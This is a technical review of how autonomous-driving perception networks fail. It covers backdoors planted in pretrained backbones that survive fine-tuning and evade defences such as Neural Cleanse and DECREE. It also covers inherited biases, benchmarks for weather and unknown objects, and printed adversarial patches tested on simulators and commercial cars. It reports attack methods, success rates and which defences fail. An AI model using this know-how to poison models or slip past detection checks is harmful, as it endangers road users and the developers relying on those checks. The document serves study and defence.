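Suppose a backbone computes two features for a picture of a road sign. Feature r is high for stop signs, and feature t is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. The head scores "stop sign" as w_r · r + w_t · t. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the head's error times the feature. The developer's pictures contain no stickers, so t is always 0 and w_t never changes. Tests on clean pictures won't reveal whether a sticker changes the score, because t is 0 in those pictures too.

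*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) gives a general reason why biases can survive fine-tuning in a linear model. Each update adds a multiple of a training image to the weights, so fine-tuning can't change how the model responds to a pattern orthogonal to all of those images. Such patterns always exist when there are fewer images than pixels.

If the developer adds a new head, w_t starts at a random value, so the sticker disturbs the output but the attacker can't choose the result. To control the result, the attacker can make the sticker raise r instead. The developer then trains the new head to treat a high r as a stop sign, and the model reports a stop sign wherever the sticker appears.

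Retraining the whole network can break either kind of backdoor, because the weights that respond to the sticker usually help detect other features too and change when retraining adjusts those features.

### Backdoors in traffic-sign networks

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a Faster R-CNN detector for US traffic signs. The triggers were images about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the sign. In one version, the network misclassified more than 90 percent of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of that of a network trained without the backdoor. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

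They then adapted the US network to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting developer might. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Swedish network built from | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |

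The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by 2.5, so about 11 points of the loss came from the backdoor. The paper's headline figure of a 25 percent drop is for a strengthened version, which was also less accurate on clean images (68.3 percent). In the US network, a group of units in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger, and they still did in the Swedish network. This fits the case of the random w_t, in which the trigger disturbs the new head without giving the attacker control over it.

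Two years later, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, gave the attacker that control. Their *latent backdoor* ties the trigger to the internal features of a class that the pretrained model doesn't yet have, and becomes active when a developer adds that class. In their test, the pretrained network recognised German signs, and the developer retrained only the last two of its eight layers to recognise 17 kinds of US sign. When the trigger was added, the network assigned every test image to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on clean images was 85.6 percent, compared with 84.7 for a network built from a clean model, so the developer had no reason to suspect a backdoor. The attacker needed only 50 pictures of the chosen class, and with a single picture the trigger still worked 70 percent of the time.

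In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) similarly planted backdoors in copies of two public backbones pretrained without class labels, an ImageNet backbone from Google and OpenAI's CLIP. They then trained small classifiers on the resulting features to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. When images had a white square in the corner, the classifiers labelled 98.9 percent of them as a priority sign with the Google backbone and 99.3 percent with CLIP, compared with about 5 percent with untampered backbones. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed with CLIP and rose by about two percentage points with Google's backbone.

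In this attack, the attacker ties the trigger to a reference picture of the chosen class, guessing that the finished classifier will label that picture correctly. The attack fails if the guess is wrong. In one test with trucks, one picture gave a success rate of 99.7 percent, while two others gave 11.6 and 0.2 percent. Using all three pictures gave 99.2 percent.

Jia and colleagues also planted backdoors for three tasks in one backbone, and each worked on at least 93 percent of images. Each task had its own trigger, a square with a distinct colour and position. The experiment shows that one downloaded backbone can compromise several functions, but it does not show that one sticker can make them all fail at once.

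The latent-backdoor and BadEncoder tests used cropped signs, with triggers covering 4 to 5 percent of the image. On a sign 30 pixels wide in a street scene, a trigger covering the same share of the sign would be about 6 pixels across.

### When the developer retrains every layer

Yao and colleagues found a simple remedy for their own attack. In a 16-layer face-recognition network with a backdoor at layer 14, retraining any earlier layer cut the attack's success rate to zero. Retraining more layers also lowered accuracy on clean images, because the developer had too little data. This might be less of a problem for a carmaker with a large collection of road images.

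Newer attacks have made this remedy less effective. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backdoor that stays dormant in the published backbone and becomes active after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The paper compares it with older attacks on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images from other classes that the trigger flipped to the attacker's class after full fine-tuning.

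| Attack | Aerial photographs | Tissue samples from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.3 | 63.3 |
| FAB | 17.9 | 58.3 |
| Latent backdoor | 0.1 | 1.9 |

On the aerial photographs, the new attack does much better than the older ones. On the tissue samples, which have only two classes, two older attacks also survived full fine-tuning, and the uncertainty ranges of all three overlap. Full fine-tuning was therefore an incomplete defence even before the new attack, though it did stop latent backdoors.

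Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can anticipate the developer's type of task and target class and can collect similar images. They don't claim that the backdoor carries over to unrelated tasks. These conditions are easy to meet in driving, because a car will predictably need to recognise pedestrians and stop signs, and there are many public collections of street images. However, the researchers tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive the longer training of a detector.

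### Few tests on detection and segmentation

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), backdoor research has traditionally focused on classification, and work on detection and segmentation is more recent. Very little of this newer work traces a backdoor from a general backbone into a detector or segmentation network that someone else has trained.

*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match and gives two reasons why a backdoor made for classification tends to fade in a detector. First, the detector's new head relies on different high-level features, so it may ignore those the trigger activates. Second, a classifier judges the whole image and can learn to associate the attacker's target class with the trigger and background together, whereas a detector must classify the small region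 that contains the trigger. The paper's attack therefore relies on simple textures, which backbones use in every task, and trains the backbone to recognise the trigger without a background.

Liu and colleagues report that a backdoor designed to make a detector report a nonexistent object, with a box around the trigger, carried over from ImageNet classifiers to object detection and instance segmentation on COCO. They also demonstrate it on 3D detection for driving, where a phantom pedestrian could make a car brake unnecessarily. As with AdvEncoder, the segmentation result provides little evidence about whether independent functions would fail together.

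Two studies plant backdoors directly in large detection and segmentation models. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) attacks detectors that find objects from a written description. In its examples, the trigger makes the detector label a motorcycle as a bus or miss cars. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a public video model on poisoned data and republishes the weights. These attacks matter to anyone who uses such a model unchanged, but neither study tests whether a new head trained on a poisoned backbone inherits the backdoor.

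None of these studies tests on road images whether the same trigger defeats both a detection head and a semantic segmentation head that share a poisoned backbone.

### Biases that nobody planted

Fine-tuning is no more likely to remove an accidental association than a planted one if the new images never contradict it. Salman and colleagues tested this with a classifier for cats and dogs. In its pretraining images, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal, none of which showed people. The model was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether they had retrained only the last layer or the whole network.

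ImageNet contains associations of this kind. A yellow disc pushes ImageNet classifiers towards "tennis ball", and a mesh pattern pushes them towards "chainlink fence". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and added the disc or the mesh to the test images. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, which did not happen with models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

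In driving, the equivalent might be a backbone that recognises bicycles partly by their riders. A detector built on it could miss a bicycle lying in the lane. None of these studies tested such a case, and all the evidence on biases comes from classifiers.

Balanced fine-tuning data reduces inherited bias, but how much depends on which layers the developer retrains. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, then spread the same square evenly across all classes in the fine-tuning data. Some of the bias remained when the backbone was frozen, but full fine-tuning removed it. A model that had learned to associate men with old age also kept that association after they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women. Most of these results are for ResNet-18, and the other architectures they tried were less affected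 by the planted square under full fine-tuning.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They confirm that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but find that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. This is consistent with Salman and colleagues, who also removed a bias by adjusting the data when they fine-tuned the whole network. However, the developer has to know which bias to correct, and with a planted backdoor, only the attacker knows what the trigger looks like.

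### Searching a model for a backdoor

*Neural Cleanse*, a widely used detection method, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. A model gets a high anomaly score if one class needs an unusually small pattern, and the method flags scores above 2. The three BadEncoder classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested scored 1.3, 1.3 and 1.9, so it flagged none of them. Neural Cleanse also needs a list of classes, which a backbone without a head doesn't have.

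*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduced DECREE, which reconstructs triggers from the backbone alone and flags unusually compact ones. Jin and colleagues tested it, Neural Cleanse and five other defences on their dormant backdoor. Six of the seven failed to remove the threat reliably, or did so only with a substantial loss of accuracy. The exception, CLIP-Inspector, works only on CLIP models. A developer who inspects a backbone on arrival may also miss this backdoor, because it can reappear after clean fine-tuning.

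Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean images, since these may be the ones that respond to a trigger. Further training then restores accuracy. The BadNets detector had such units. Against latent backdoors, however, pruning began to work only after removing a quarter of the units, and Yao and colleagues judged the eventual loss of accuracy too large for practical use. Blurring the input also reduced accuracy, which fell below 65 percent by the time the trigger's success rate was under 20 percent.

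Other defences do not change the model but screen each image as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs only the image and the suspect backbone, and reports better results than earlier methods on several types of backbone. *DEFUSE* (2026) reconstructs an image from the backbone's features and checks whether its content matches the original. In a car, such a check would have to keep up with the camera, and reconstructing every frame would take a lot of computing power. The car would also need a way to continue safely after an alarm, and a false alarm at speed could itself be dangerous.

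### Checking where the weights came from

Developers can avoid some of these problems by controlling what they download. For example, they can check a file against its published *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks, and found that 22 of its entries had no hash. One popular model didn't match its published hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources, secure downloads and digital signatures, which show who published a file.

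These checks detect files that were swapped or altered after publication. They don't help if the publisher is dishonest, or if an attacker slipped poisoned images into the pretraining data. DINOv3's training images, for example, came from public Instagram posts, which in principle anyone can make. A developer who starts from a model such as VGGT would also have to check the DINOv2 backbone it builds on.

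The researchers planted all the backdoors in these studies themselves, and none of the studies reports one in a vehicle on the road. Even the Post-it test used a photograph, taken with no cars nearby. A real case would be hard to recognise, because the network would behave normally in every test without the trigger, and investigators would need access to the network's weights to look for a backdoor.

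## Tests on road images in bad weather and with unfamiliar objects

Fog, darkness or a mattress in the lane can make a perception network fail even without an attacker. Researchers measure these failures by altering road images or collecting difficult ones. Sharing a backbone can also be an advantage, because one that works well in fog can help every function built on it.

### Simulated damage in 2019

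In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied 15 types of simulated damage, each at five strengths, to test images from three datasets. They had trained the detectors only on undamaged images. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept half of its mAP on COCO but only a third on Cityscapes, where mAP fell from 36.4 to 12.2 percent. Street scenes contain many small objects, which probably explains much of the difference.

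They also compared backbones and heads on COCO. The table gives mAP in percent. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet, and the Cascade detectors refine their boxes in several steps.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Damaged | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57 |
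| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50 |

The third and fifth detectors are equally good on clean images, but the one with the larger backbone scores 2.7 points higher on damaged ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't recover information the backbone has lost. These backbones differ in size and design, so the table doesn't show what pretraining contributes.

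Another of their experiments did change the pretraining. They repainted ImageNet photographs in the style of random paintings, which replaces the texture and keeps the shapes. Adding these pictures to the backbone's pretraining raised AP50 on damaged VOC images from 45.7 to 50.6 percent, but mAP on damaged COCO images rose only from 15.5 to 16.0 percent. COCO has far more training images than VOC, so training the detector on it may have overwritten more of what the backbone had learned. Repainting the detection images themselves helped more, raising mAP on damaged Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2 percent with almost no loss on clean ones.

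The results on real weather were milder. A detector trained on clear-weather frames from BDD100K scored 27.8 percent in clear weather, 27.6 on frames labelled rainy and 23.6 on snowy ones. The rainy score is weak evidence of robustness to rain, because many of those frames show only a wet road. Night caused a larger drop, from 30.0 to 21.5 percent, for a detector trained on daytime frames. In a realistic simulation of dense fog on Cityscapes, mAP fell from 36.4 to 18.7. Fog of that density lets through a fraction e^(−0.02d) of the light from an object d metres away, or about 21 percent for the example pedestrian at 77 metres.

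In the same year, Kamann and Rother tested the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes images with 19 types of damage. The table gives mIoU in percent, averaged over all severity levels of each type, except for noise, where they averaged only the three mildest levels.

| Backbone | Clean | Motion blur | Fog | Snow | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 53.5 | 47.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
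| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| Xception-71, different head | 78.8 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 14.4 | 7.3 |

Xception-71 was the most robust backbone overall. But in simulated snow, no backbone reached 20 percent, and both ResNets did worse than the much smaller MobileNet-V2. In blurred images, the networks missed distant people or labelled them as riders.

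The system in the last row has the same backbone but a different module for combining features at several scales, which an automated search designed for accuracy on clean images. The new module gained 0.2 points on clean images but lost half the score under noise. A head can therefore make a system much less robust than its backbone allows. The detectors in the other study didn't show this effect.

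### Damage to part of the image

Low sun or dirt on the lens often spoils only part of a frame. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, tested how such partial damage affects 14 segmentation networks on Cityscapes. They divided each image into 256-by-256-pixel squares, damaged each square with a probability of one half, and measured accuracy separately inside and outside the damaged squares. The accuracy outside shows how much the damage affects predictions for the intact parts of the image.

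The table gives accuracy in percent at the strongest level of damage. The paper calls the measure pixel accuracy, but scores of about 80 percent on clean images are unusually low for pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, which suggests that the scores are averages over classes.

| Network | Clean | Snow: inside | Snow: outside | Noise: inside | Noise: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 (transformer) | 80.9 | 21.1 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 77.7 |
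| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 22.3 | 66.1 | 16.3 | 58.1 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 11.6 | 60.4 | 15.6 | 59.8 |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 12.2 | 52.8 |

Noise elsewhere in the image lowered DeepLabV3's score in undamaged squares by more than 22 points, and SegFormer's by about 3. SegFormer had no advantage inside the snowy squares. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest that attention lets a transformer such as SegFormer use the undamaged parts of the image.

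The ranking reversed when the researchers replaced the natural damage with an attack. They confined the perturbation to one square at the centre of the image and measured accuracy everywhere else. A single attack tends to change the predicted labels of pixels in one class and leave others alone, so they ran several, aiming each new one at the pixels that were still labelled correctly. They counted a pixel as lost if any of the attacks changed its label.

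An attack confined to a square of 100 by 100 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, reduced a transformer's accuracy outside the square from 73 to 25 percent. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet was much less affected. With a square of 200 by 200 pixels, the SegFormers lost about 60 percent of their accuracy outside it under one attack and about 95 percent under five. The 95 percent figure combines the results of the five attacks, so no single altered image caused a loss that large.

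This is probably because attention carries information across the whole image, so it can bring clean information into a damaged area but also spread an attack beyond one. But only two of the 14 networks are transformers, both small SegFormers. PSPNet, a convolutional network that pools context from wide areas, also lost a lot of accuracy to the larger square, so how far a network spreads information may matter more than whether it uses attention. In a multi-task network, a backbone that spreads information widely could carry damage at one edge of the frame to both heads' outputs elsewhere, though the experiments included no detector.

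The researchers also took a weighted average of the outputs of a SegFormer and a convolutional network. With well-chosen weights, the pair kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attack, even though the attacks targeted the pair, and gained much of the SegFormer's resistance to noise. This approach requires running two backbones.

### Broad pretraining in real fog, night, rain and snow

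The BRAVO challenge tests how reliable segmentation networks are on the road. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on its first edition, which drew nearly 100 submissions. The test images include real ACDC images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and real scenes with unusual objects on the road. Four more sets contain Cityscapes images altered by adding raindrops on the lens, light flares or unusual objects, or by replacing the surface of roads and pavements.

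One set of measures scores networks on correct labels and on low confidence where their labels are wrong. A second set scores how well they flag unknown objects. The *BRAVO index* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. One entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 got an index of 33.6.

In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) put a single linear layer on DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes alone. This simple model won with an index of 77.9, compared with 67.8 for the best entry from another team and 47.1 for a SegFormer baseline.

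They also ran a fairly well-controlled test of pretraining. They compared two small transformers of the same size, DINOv2 and a DeiT III pretrained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. They gave both the same linear head and trained them on Cityscapes. The first row of the table shows ordinary mIoU. The other rows combine several measures, including the quality of the confidence scores.

| Test | DeiT III | DINOv2 |
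|---|---|---|
| mIoU, averaged over all sets with scored labels | 44.9 | 66.5 |
| ACDC: fog, night, rain, snow | 58.8 | 66.9 |
| Light flares | 71.4 | 70.6 |
| Real unknown objects | 50.1 | 83.1 |
| BRAVO index | 54.1 | 69.9 |

Vu and colleagues stress the value of large-scale pretraining, and this comparison supports that view. However, DINOv2 and DeiT III differ in training method as well as in the amount of data, so the data may not explain the whole gain. The gain was large for unknown objects, moderate in real bad weather and absent for light flares. A bigger backbone added little on ACDC, where the large DINOv2 scored 69.4 and the giant one 67.7. An entry that chose among several specialist models scored 66.6 on ACDC and beat every DINOv2 entry on raindrops and flares.

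The choice of head also affected the results. When Kerssies and colleagues replaced the linear layer on the giant DINOv2 with a Mask2Former head, mIoU rose slightly, from 77.6 to 78.2 percent, but the BRAVO index fell from 76.1 to 64.5 because the confidence scores became much less reliable on ordinary objects.

A second track let teams train on several driving datasets, but its best entry reached an index of only 62.6. The organisers call it their most surprising finding that the extra road images did not help more, though different teams entered the two tracks with different networks. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same test images and added a track for networks trained only on synthetic images.

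*U-SEG* (2026), a more recent study of how well segmentation networks estimate their own uncertainty, is less favourable to DINOv2. Other backbones often matched or beat it. On Cityscapes and VIPER, a set of street scenes from a video game, DINOv2 mostly trailed a plain ResNet-50, even after the researchers tried longer training and several ways of freezing parts of the backbone. On the more varied ADE20K, a small DINOv2 easily beat the ResNet-50. *U-SEG* attributes this to the lack of variety in the two road datasets. That can't be the whole explanation, because other groups have trained DINOv2 on Cityscapes with good results. Its advantage evidently depends on the training recipe.

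Newer backbones may do better in fog or snow, but the high Cityscapes score that Siméoni and colleagues reached with DINOv3 doesn't establish this, because Cityscapes contains neither.

Broad pretraining can bring a developer both a benefit and a security risk. Kerssies and colleagues trained the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate because that gave better results. As with *Foundation4D*, such slow training should also make a backbone attack easier. BRAVO includes no attacks, so its scores don't measure that risk. Fog and darkness are routine, though, so a developer could reasonably accept some extra exposure to attack for a large gain in bad weather.

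### Objects outside the list of classes

Suppose a mattress in the lane belongs to no class that the car's networks were trained on. The detector may miss it, because its training treated every unlabelled region as background, or may report it as some other object. A segmentation network, by contrast, has to give every pixel one of its known labels. If it labels the mattress "car", the planner still has an obstacle to avoid, but if it labels it "road", the planner may steer into it.

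Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, note that such wrong labels often come with high confidence. This is partly because *softmax*, the usual formula for computing confidence, turns class scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a road pixel that scores 10 for "road" and 7 for every other class gets a confidence of 53 percent. A mattress pixel that scores 1 for "road" and −2 for every other class gets the same confidence, even though it fits no class well. The highest raw score still distinguishes the two pixels, since it is 10 for the road and 1 for the mattress.

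Shoeb and colleagues compare methods that give every pixel a suspicion score, using two image datasets of real road obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 different obstacles. LostAndFound has 1,043 images that look much like Cityscapes. The main measure is average precision, computed by ranking pixels from most to least suspicious.

Softmax confidence has an average precision of only 15.7 percent on the first collection and 30.1 percent on the second. RbA, a method built on Mask2Former, reaches 95.1 and 79.3 percent, but its false alarm rate varies far more between the collections. At a threshold that detects 95 percent of obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags 0.08 percent of ordinary pixels on the first collection and 22.6 percent on the second, which could make it unusable on obstacles like those in the second.

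RbA and many of the other strong methods train on objects from outside the driving data, often cut from COCO and pasted into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a network may learn to recognise those objects and still miss new ones.

They also tried three simple methods on a DINOv2 backbone. The best, which trains the network to be unsure about pasted objects, scored 81.5 percent on SegmentMeIfYouCan and 85.4 percent on LostAndFound. The same method's published results with another network were 85.1 and 77.9 percent, so DINOv2 did slightly worse on the first collection and better on the second. Without the pasted objects, the highest raw score on DINOv2 reached only 42.7 and 60.2 percent, so training on them made a large difference.

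BRAVO gives stronger evidence that the backbone matters, because the head and the method stayed the same. Replacing the small DeiT III with the small DINOv2 raised average precision on unknown objects from 30.0 to 58.9 percent. A likely reason is that DINOv2's pretraining images contained many such objects, so its features distinguish them even though none of the 19 classes describes them.

False alarms are still a serious problem, because a car could not brake for all of them. Of the entries Kerssies and colleagues tested, the giant DINOv2 with a Mask2Former head had the fewest, but it still mislabeled 4.5 percent of ordinary pixels as unknown when it detected 95 percent of the unknown ones. In an image the size of the example photograph, that is about 94,000 pixels, or 94 times the area of the distant pedestrian's box.

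### Failures on the same frame

None of these benchmarks measures how often a detector and a segmentation network miss the same object in the same frame. Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors, while BRAVO and the obstacle collections test segmentation. Yamada and Otani used the same backbones for both tasks but different test photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also scores the two tasks separately.

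Average scores don't show how often two networks miss the same object, because the same two miss rates are compatible with many joint misses or few. The damaged Cityscapes images would be enough for a first measurement, in which researchers would count the pedestrians that both networks miss and compare the counts for networks with a shared backbone and networks with unrelated ones.

Sharing a backbone could still reduce how often both functions miss the same pedestrian. Suppose two functions on separate, ordinary backbones each miss 10 percent of pedestrians in fog, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. By the earlier formula, both would miss the same 2.8 percent of pedestrians. If a broadly pretrained shared backbone halved each miss rate but raised the correlation to 0.5, this would fall to 2.6 percent. Two different broadly pretrained backbones that kept the correlation at 0.2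 would lower it to 1.2 percent, but the car would have to run both.

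## Tests with printed objects, commercial cars and whole driving systems

An attacker can put a poster at the roadside or a sticker on a road sign without access to a car's computer. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that such printed patches can still work when the angle or the light changes, unlike noise computed for a single image. A patch that causes errors in many frames may still not change what the car does, because the car's software combines detections over time before acting. Physical objects have mostly been far less effective than the digital attacks would suggest, with some clear exceptions.

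### Billboards beside the road

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches on segmentation networks fast enough to use in a car. They pasted the patches into Cityscapes images, put them on billboards in the driving simulator CARLA, and printed one on a real billboard outdoors. They optimised some patches without regard to viewing conditions and others with *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which optimises a patch's average effect over many random changes in position, size and brightness.

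The patches made without EOT disrupted segmentation of the Cityscapes images more than the EOT patches did, but had no adversarial effect in the simulator. The EOT patches had only a limited effect in the simulator and outdoors, and Nesti and colleagues question whether such attacks matter in practice. A badly chosen loss probably doesn't explain the limited effect, because their attack gives correctly and incorrectly classified pixels different weights, much as SegPGD does. They also designed patches for a particular billboard using the exact geometry of the street. These worked better in the simulator than the EOT patches, but an attacker would need a detailed digital model of the place. The outdoor results are preliminary, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

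*On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) extended the same group's tests to attacks with several patches, using three networks, ICNet, DDRNet and BiSeNet. The damage often stayed close to the patch, so a poster at the roadside would mainly endanger someone standing near it and have less effect on the labels of a pedestrian farther along the road. Two patches did more damage than one, which matters in cities with many billboards and signs.

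This confinement may depend on the network. In digital tests by Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, the effects of local attacks spread much further in SegFormer than in DeepLabV3. The three networks in the billboard tests are lightweight designs built for speed, so a car that uses a large transformer backbone could behave differently.

Printed patches can also change the label of the object they are attached to. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a printed patch made a network label a real cylinder as a cube. The tests used 100 photographs of simple shapes from ten viewpoints, a much easier setting than a street.

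Two surveys from 2022 suggest that researchers then knew less about physical attacks on segmentation than on detection. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* found few studies of physical attacks on segmentation. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* cites the billboard experiments as evidence that patches corrupt segmentation less easily than classification or detection. That comparison draws on different studies, so the difference may not be due to the task.

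### Missed stop signs and the braking distance

Researchers have mostly tested attacks on object detection using stop signs. Three attacks that print a pattern on the sign, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), reportedly made the detector miss the sign in 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent of video frames, respectively. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, noted that most attacks targeted a single component and that nobody had yet studied whether the errors carried over to later stages of the driving software.

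In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the three stop-sign attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They placed full-size printed signs at the roadside, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then simulated a drive in which detections were dropped at the measured rates and tracking, planning and braking software controlled the car. At 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign, although the most effective had an average success rate of 71.2 percent against the detectors.

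That average exaggerates the attack's effect. It covers nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres, the detector, an old YOLOv2, never recognised the clean sign either. In the four nearer ranges, the detector missed the altered sign in 35 percent of frames on average and the clean sign in 24 percent, so the attack accounted for only about 11 percentage points.

Tracking explains much of the rest. A tracker starts following an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row, four and six respectively in Baidu's Apollo driving software. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop under hard braking, so a hiding attack has to work before the car gets that close. At 15 to 20 metres, a YOLOv3 detector still recognised the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4 percent of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of six in a row would be 0.096⁶,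 or less than one in a million.

Misses in neighbouring frames are probably not independent, because the light and the viewing angle barely change between them. The simulation dropped detections at random, which makes long runs of misses less likely and may understate the danger of the attacks.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which detecting the sign still affects braking, and to account for how long the sign appears at each size in the camera image. Each entry in the table is the percentage of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

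| Detector and attack | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 | 0 | 100 |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The YOLOv2 attack's success rate rose only from 71.2 to 87.8 percent overall, but from 33.1 to 84.6 percent at the distances that matter for braking. Slower cars were safer, probably because they can brake later, when the sign is close and harder to hide.

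The finding that existing attacks never succeed also depends on how hard the car is assumed to brake. From 35 mph, a car stops in about 20 metres when braking at 6 m/s² and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². With the harder braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations under any of three tracker settings. With the gentler braking, it caused violations in 20 to 50 percent of runs.

Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. With an existing attack, a pattern worn on a T-shirt, an average of 47 percent of simulated runs ended in a collision across three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version raised this to 82 percent. Wang and colleagues added the patterns to real video digitally. They reported no baseline rate for ordinary clothes, so it is hard to know how many of the collisions the patterns caused. Tracking evidently doesn't always cancel out a detector's errors.

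### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

Some of the same researchers then tested the three attacks on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4 to keep the makers anonymous. They computed the attack patterns on two academic detectors, YOLOv5 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

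Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and academic detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers for attacks transferred between models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. FTE's developers had also reported success on one unidentified car model, but FTE never worked against these four cars.

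| Car | Keeps signs in memory | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | 0 of 6 | not supported |
| C2 | yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | yes | not supported | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | yes | not supported | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks on C2, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, worked every time. Because each succeeded from a different detector, the results give no sign of a shared backbone. If C2's network had shared important features with one of these detectors, we might expect both attacks to work best when computed on that detector.

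To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present when they drove past the place where it had been. A tracker would normally have dropped the sign within about three seconds. These three cars apparently store the sign's position and clear it only after passing that point.

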